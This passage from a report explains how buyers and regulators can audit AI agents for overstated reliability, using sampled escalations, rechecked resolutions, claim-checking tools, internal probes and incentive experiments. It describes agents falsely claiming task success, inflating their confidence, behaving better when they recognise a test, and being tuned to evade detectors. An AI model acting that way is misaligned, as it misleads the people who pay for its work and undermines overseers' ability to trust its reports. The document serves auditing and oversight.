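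A more controlled method is to find the agent's switch point, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did. GPT-5-mini's switch point was 53%, so for a buyer whose threshold is 75%, it is 22 points too willing to act, however well it estimates its own accuracy.

### Cases the agent passed on

An auditor who reads ordinary business records sees outcomes only for cases where the agent acted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions, where nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The same problem arises in lending, where researchers who tested algorithms only on approved applicants got a misleading picture of how accurate the algorithms were for all applicants.

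An agent might receive 1,000 cases, act on 700 and get 630 of those right. It escalates the other 300 to a person, who resolves them. The vendor can truthfully report that the agent was right in 90% of the cases it acted on, but the records don't show whether the 300 escalations were necessary.

To find out, the auditor can choose 100 of the 300 at random and let the agent finish them in a test copy of the buyer's systems, where it can't issue a real refund. If it gets 40 right, escalating was usually correct, because 40% is far below the 75% threshold. The agent's success rate over all 1,000 cases would then be about 75%. If it gets 90 right, most of the escalations probably wasted the buyer's money.

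A test copy can't reproduce everything, such as how a real customer would have answered a question. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar gap in medicine, where treatment decisions can prevent doctors from seeing whether a patient would have recovered. It uses experts' judgements for those patients and evaluates those cases separately from the ones where the outcome is certain. An agent's auditor could do the same and label the expert estimates as such.

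The auditor has to choose cases at random because a sample of suspicious or convenient cases can make quality look better or worse than it is. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves this for an auditor who checks every case with an automatic score above 0.5 and only a few of the others. If the auditor checks 10% of the others, the checked cases average about 0.70 when true quality matches the score and about 0.30 when it runs opposite to the score, although the true average is 0.50 both times. The auditor can correct for this by weighting the cases, so that one with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times.

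*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this correction into a method for continuous checks. A person reviews every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-checks a small random share of the rest. The method then adjusts the threshold based on the errors the reviewer finds.

Suppose the buyer wants no more than 10% of errors to escape review and spot-checks 5% of the confident decisions. An error found in a spot check probably represents about 20 similar errors, so it raises the confidence threshold for skipping routine review by 17 steps. An error found in a routine review lowers the threshold by a tenth of a step. The share of errors that escape settles near 10% even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated or the agent adapts to earlier audits. An agent that claimed certainty about everything would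 gain little, because a person would end up reviewing about 90% of its work.

The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If each step changes the threshold by 0.01, the expected share of errors that escape is within three percentage points of the target after 4,000 errors, but could be 60 points away after 200. A small business may never see enough errors for the method to help.

The same spot checks can reveal and correct overconfidence while the agent works. If the agent is right on 70% of the decisions it rates at 90% confidence, a second version of the method then treats a 90% rating as 70%.

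### Rechecking cases counted as resolved

Under resolution-based pricing, the buyer also needs to know how many of the cases it paid for the agent really solved. The auditor should sample confirmed resolutions separately from those in which the customer simply stopped replying. Suppose an agent has 10,000 paid resolutions, 4,000 of them confirmed and 6,000 silent, and the auditor rechecks 200 of each:

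| | Paid cases | Really solved, in the sample | Estimated number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed | 4,000 | 190 of 200 (95%) | 3,800 |
| Customer went silent | 6,000 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 4,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | – | 8,000 (80%) |

The standard error of the total is about two points. The buyer paid $0.99 each for cases the agent hadn't solved, roughly $1,980 in total, and also bore whatever costs the unsolved problems caused.

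The auditor should also sample cases that the vendor didn't count as resolved, since some of those customers may have got what they needed. *Who Is the Regression About? (2026)*, which covers audits of labels that AI systems assign, warns that checking only the flagged records is common but can miss the errors that matter most. It also recommends hiding the outcome from the person who checks the label, which here means the reviewer shouldn't know whether the vendor charged for the case. Small samples may be inconclusive, as in one of the paper's tests, where a pilot of 400 records contained only four missed cases.

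A reviewer needs to check whether the refund went through, not just read the conversation, and may have to contact some of the silent customers. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) shows what goes wrong when a language model reads only the text. Advani compared agents' claims with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public test that Sierra hosts.

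Advani asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether an agent had completed its task. When one false claim of success and one real success were picked at random, the best setup rated the false claim as more suspicious only 65% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise this above 65%. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success, but agents that had failed often used it too. Newer judges may do better, but the result is a reason to doubt a check like Zendesk's, in which a language model decides from the conversation whether the vendor can charge.

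Independent verification seems to help more. Agents falsely claimed success in 45–47% of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked. Only the telecom tasks had this check, so other differences between the tasks could explain part of the drop.

### Comparing final reports with tool records

A coding agent's work is easier to audit than a conversation, because its software logs the files it opens and the commands it runs. The auditor can check each claim in the agent's final report against those logs. If the agent says that all tests passed, the log should show that it ran them on the latest version of the code and that they passed.

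Planted defects provide another check, but only if a competent reviewer could find them. Before using a defect, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model given only the relevant files would report it and would stop reporting it once they removed it. They also gave their language-model judge a program-generated list of unread files instead of the full transcript. The judge only had to decide whether the report was consistent with that list, so confident wording was less likely to mislead it.

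Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that checks reports from real coding sessions. It uses GPT-6 Astra to find each checkable claim, compare it with the earlier records and quote the evidence for its verdict. The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports and compared its results with those of the same model given one simple request to find false or unsupported claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
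|---|---|---|
| Share of false or unsupported claims it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Overall score (macro-F1) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

FaithDetector's overall score combines its accuracy on true and false claims. If a set of reports contained 100 false or unsupported claims, the tool would catch about 87 and wrongly flag about nine others. The total of 96 would be close to the actual 100, but some individual claims would be misjudged, so the tool is better suited to estimating how often an agent overclaims than to settling a dispute about one report.

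In one case, FaithDetector correctly flagged a report that promised a list with "infinite scroll" when the code used a "Load more" button. One of its false alarms concerned a standard installation command that normally creates a file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed, but the human annotators accepted it. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations could share the detector's errors, and that they tested it only on public projects.

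Cheaper tools can work too. Advani trained simple classifiers on patterns of words or software calls. At the same review budget, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best language-model judge. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model's final report would falsely claim that the task was complete.

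| Tool | What it reads | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best language-model judge (Advani) | Customer-service conversation | 65% |
| Word classifier (Advani) | Customer-service conversation | 83% |
| Call classifier (Advani) | Software calls in personal apps | 95% |
| Best language-model judge (Xu and colleagues) | Report, files and execution records | 82–84% |
| Internal probe (Xu and colleagues) | Model's internal activity | 91–93% |

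A tool ranks a pair of runs correctly if it rates the one with a false claim of success as more suspicious. The two studies used different tasks, so the figures are comparable only within each study. The probe often showed a raised risk before the agent wrote its report, which could let the vendor step in early. But using the probe requires access to the model's internals, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

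### Linking the bias to the incentive

All of these methods can show that an agent overstates its reliability. To show that an incentive causes this, the auditor has to change the incentive and keep everything else the same. The simplest way is to give one model the same tasks with and without a reward for being relied on, as Arghal and colleagues did with mathematics questions.

Suppose the model attempts 400 tasks under each condition and produces these results:

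| | With the reward | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 85% | 81% | +4 points |
| Success rate | 70% | 75% | −5 points |
| Signed gap | 15 points | 6 points | +9 points |

The gap is 15 points with the reward and six without it, so the auditor attributes the other nine points to the incentive. The standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true effect is at least 3.8 points. Using the same tasks in both conditions usually makes the estimate more precise.

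Only four of the nine points come from higher stated confidence. The other five come from worse work, possibly because the longer instructions distracted the model. To check, the auditor can add a condition with instructions of the same length and style that reward accuracy instead of reliance. If the gap grows just as much there, the reward for reliance isn't the cause. The case for an incentive effect is stronger if the gap also widens as the reward for reliance increases.

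Even mild wording can change a model's answers. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with wording that praised either caution or competence. Praising caution reduced the number of wrong but confident answers, while praising competence led to shorter, riskier answers.

A test of this kind shows how a model responds to a reward that someone describes to it. A real agent usually has no information about how its vendor gets paid, so the vendor's incentive would have to reach it through training, instructions or software. Other comparisons can look for those routes:

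| What the auditor compares | What a difference would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One model with and without a stated reward | The model exaggerates when this pays | Whether the product gives it such a reward |
| The underlying model alone and inside the product | The vendor's instructions or software add to the bias | Why the vendor chose them |
| Similar billed and unbilled cases | The agent's behaviour follows the fee | Whether the customers or tasks also differ |
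| Successive versions on the same tasks | Updates changed the agent's confidence | Whether the vendor wanted that change |

A vendor's instructions can greatly affect how often its agent falsely claims to have completed a task. When Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B tasks that often involved missing files or sources, it falsely claimed completion in 80.9% of runs when instructed not to give up easily, 73.6% with neutral instructions, and 33.1% when instructed to report failures honestly. For Gemma3-12B, the rate was 57.9% with both the instruction not to give up and neutral instructions, but 37.7% with the honesty instruction. A vendor that never pressures its agent could therefore still be responsible for many false reports that an honesty instruction would have prevented.

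An auditor can treat a billing change as a natural experiment. In late 2025, Fin began charging for handoffs planned in a Procedure, but handoffs under a buyer's general rules stayed free. Suppose planned handoffs then rose from 10% to 14% of eligible cases, and free ones from 10% to 11%. The extra three points would suggest that the fee affected escalation. But buyers write the Procedures, so the auditor would have to limit the comparison to buyers who hadn't changed theirs. If a vendor sells both per-resolution and per-conversation plans, the auditor could also compare handoffs between the two, although buyers who choose different plans may have different customers.

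An auditor can detect a slow drift towards overconfidence by comparing successive versions of an agent. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the agent's signed gap (its stated confidence minus its actual success rate), five increases in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The auditor needs to keep old versions and run every version on the same tasks, because users give newer agents harder work. A drift wouldn't show the vendor's motive, since it could be a by-product of training for higher test scores.

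Evidence of intent has to come from people and documents. The company's records would link the incentive to the product if they showed that it compared a version with a 6-point gap to one with a 15-point gap and chose the second because it resolved more paid cases. The motive would be less clear if the second version was also faster and cheaper.

### Agents and vendors that adapt to the audit

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it does at work, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment. Ahmed and colleagues found that test-like wording made GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, but didn't consistently make the model more accurate. They recommend using neutral wording, or running each task with both test-like and neutral wording and reporting the difference. An audit of past work avoids this problem because the agent did the work before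 anyone selected it for review.

Vendors who know how an audit works can also tune an agent to pass it. If a classifier flags certain closing phrases, the vendor can train the agent to use others. Yang and colleagues warn that using an imperfect detector as a training signal may teach agents to evade it. Using secret tasks that change with each audit and keeping the detector out of training both make such tuning harder.

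Providers can game some rules even if the auditor keeps the tasks secret and measures everything correctly. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that a regulator who sees only a system's results can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market without driving away compliant ones only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. This means that any random mixture of failing systems must also fail, and so must a system exactly on the limit.

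A rule that the signed gap must be within five points of zero doesn't meet this condition. A vendor with two agents that each fail the rule, one 15 points overconfident and the other 15 points underconfident, could pass by sending half of its tasks to each and reporting a gap of zero. A one-sided rule that the gap must be below five points does meet the condition, because mixing two agents above the limit can't bring the average below it.

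Checklists usually fail the condition. Suppose the rule requires a gap below five points on both refunds and technical questions. One agent has a gap of eight points on refunds and none on technical questions, and another has the reverse. A vendor that chooses between them at random has a gap of four points on each and passes both tests, although neither agent has improved.

Singh and colleagues describe rules that work like a bet, in which a non-compliant provider expects to lose money. For example, a regulator could take a deposit of $100 for each audited task and return:

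**$100 × [1.05 − (q − y)]**

A vendor with a gap of 15 points gets back $90 on average and one with no gap gets $105, so only vendors with a gap below five points expect to profit. The regulator doesn't need to know beforehand which vendors are honest. But the rule pays a vendor even more if its agent is underconfident, and such an agent would interrupt people needlessly. The rule also lets a vendor offset overconfidence on hard tasks with underconfidence on easy ones. A buyer would still have to count needless escalations and measure how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures.

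### Disputed results and missing records

People don't always agree on whether an agent succeeded. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that developers had challenged and agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of them (14%), the records were still too incomplete to classify the problem. An auditor can handle such cases by calculating the success rate twice, counting them first as failures and then as successes. If 400 tasks include 270 clear successes, 110 clear failures and 20 disputed results, the success rate is between 67.5% and 72.5%. An agent that stated 85% confidence would be overconfident by 12.5 to 17.5 points, however the disputed results were counted. If the gap were only two points, the disputed results could change the conclusion.

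Lack of access is often the larger obstacle. A buyer can test an agent's stated confidence from the outside, but needs tool records to check its reports and a test copy to examine its escalations. Comparing the product with its underlying model requires the vendor's exact instructions and settings, or at least the name of the model. A probe like the one by Xu and colleagues requires access to the model's internals, which most buyers of proprietary agents don't have.

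A large buyer can ask for a contract that provides some of what an audit needs, including complete logs, notice of version changes and permission to rerun escalated cases. A small business usually has to accept standard terms, so it would depend on a regulator, an insurer or an independent certifier to get the records. Vendors have some reason to keep these records anyway, because a well-documented audit could provide the evidence they need before advertising an accuracy figure.
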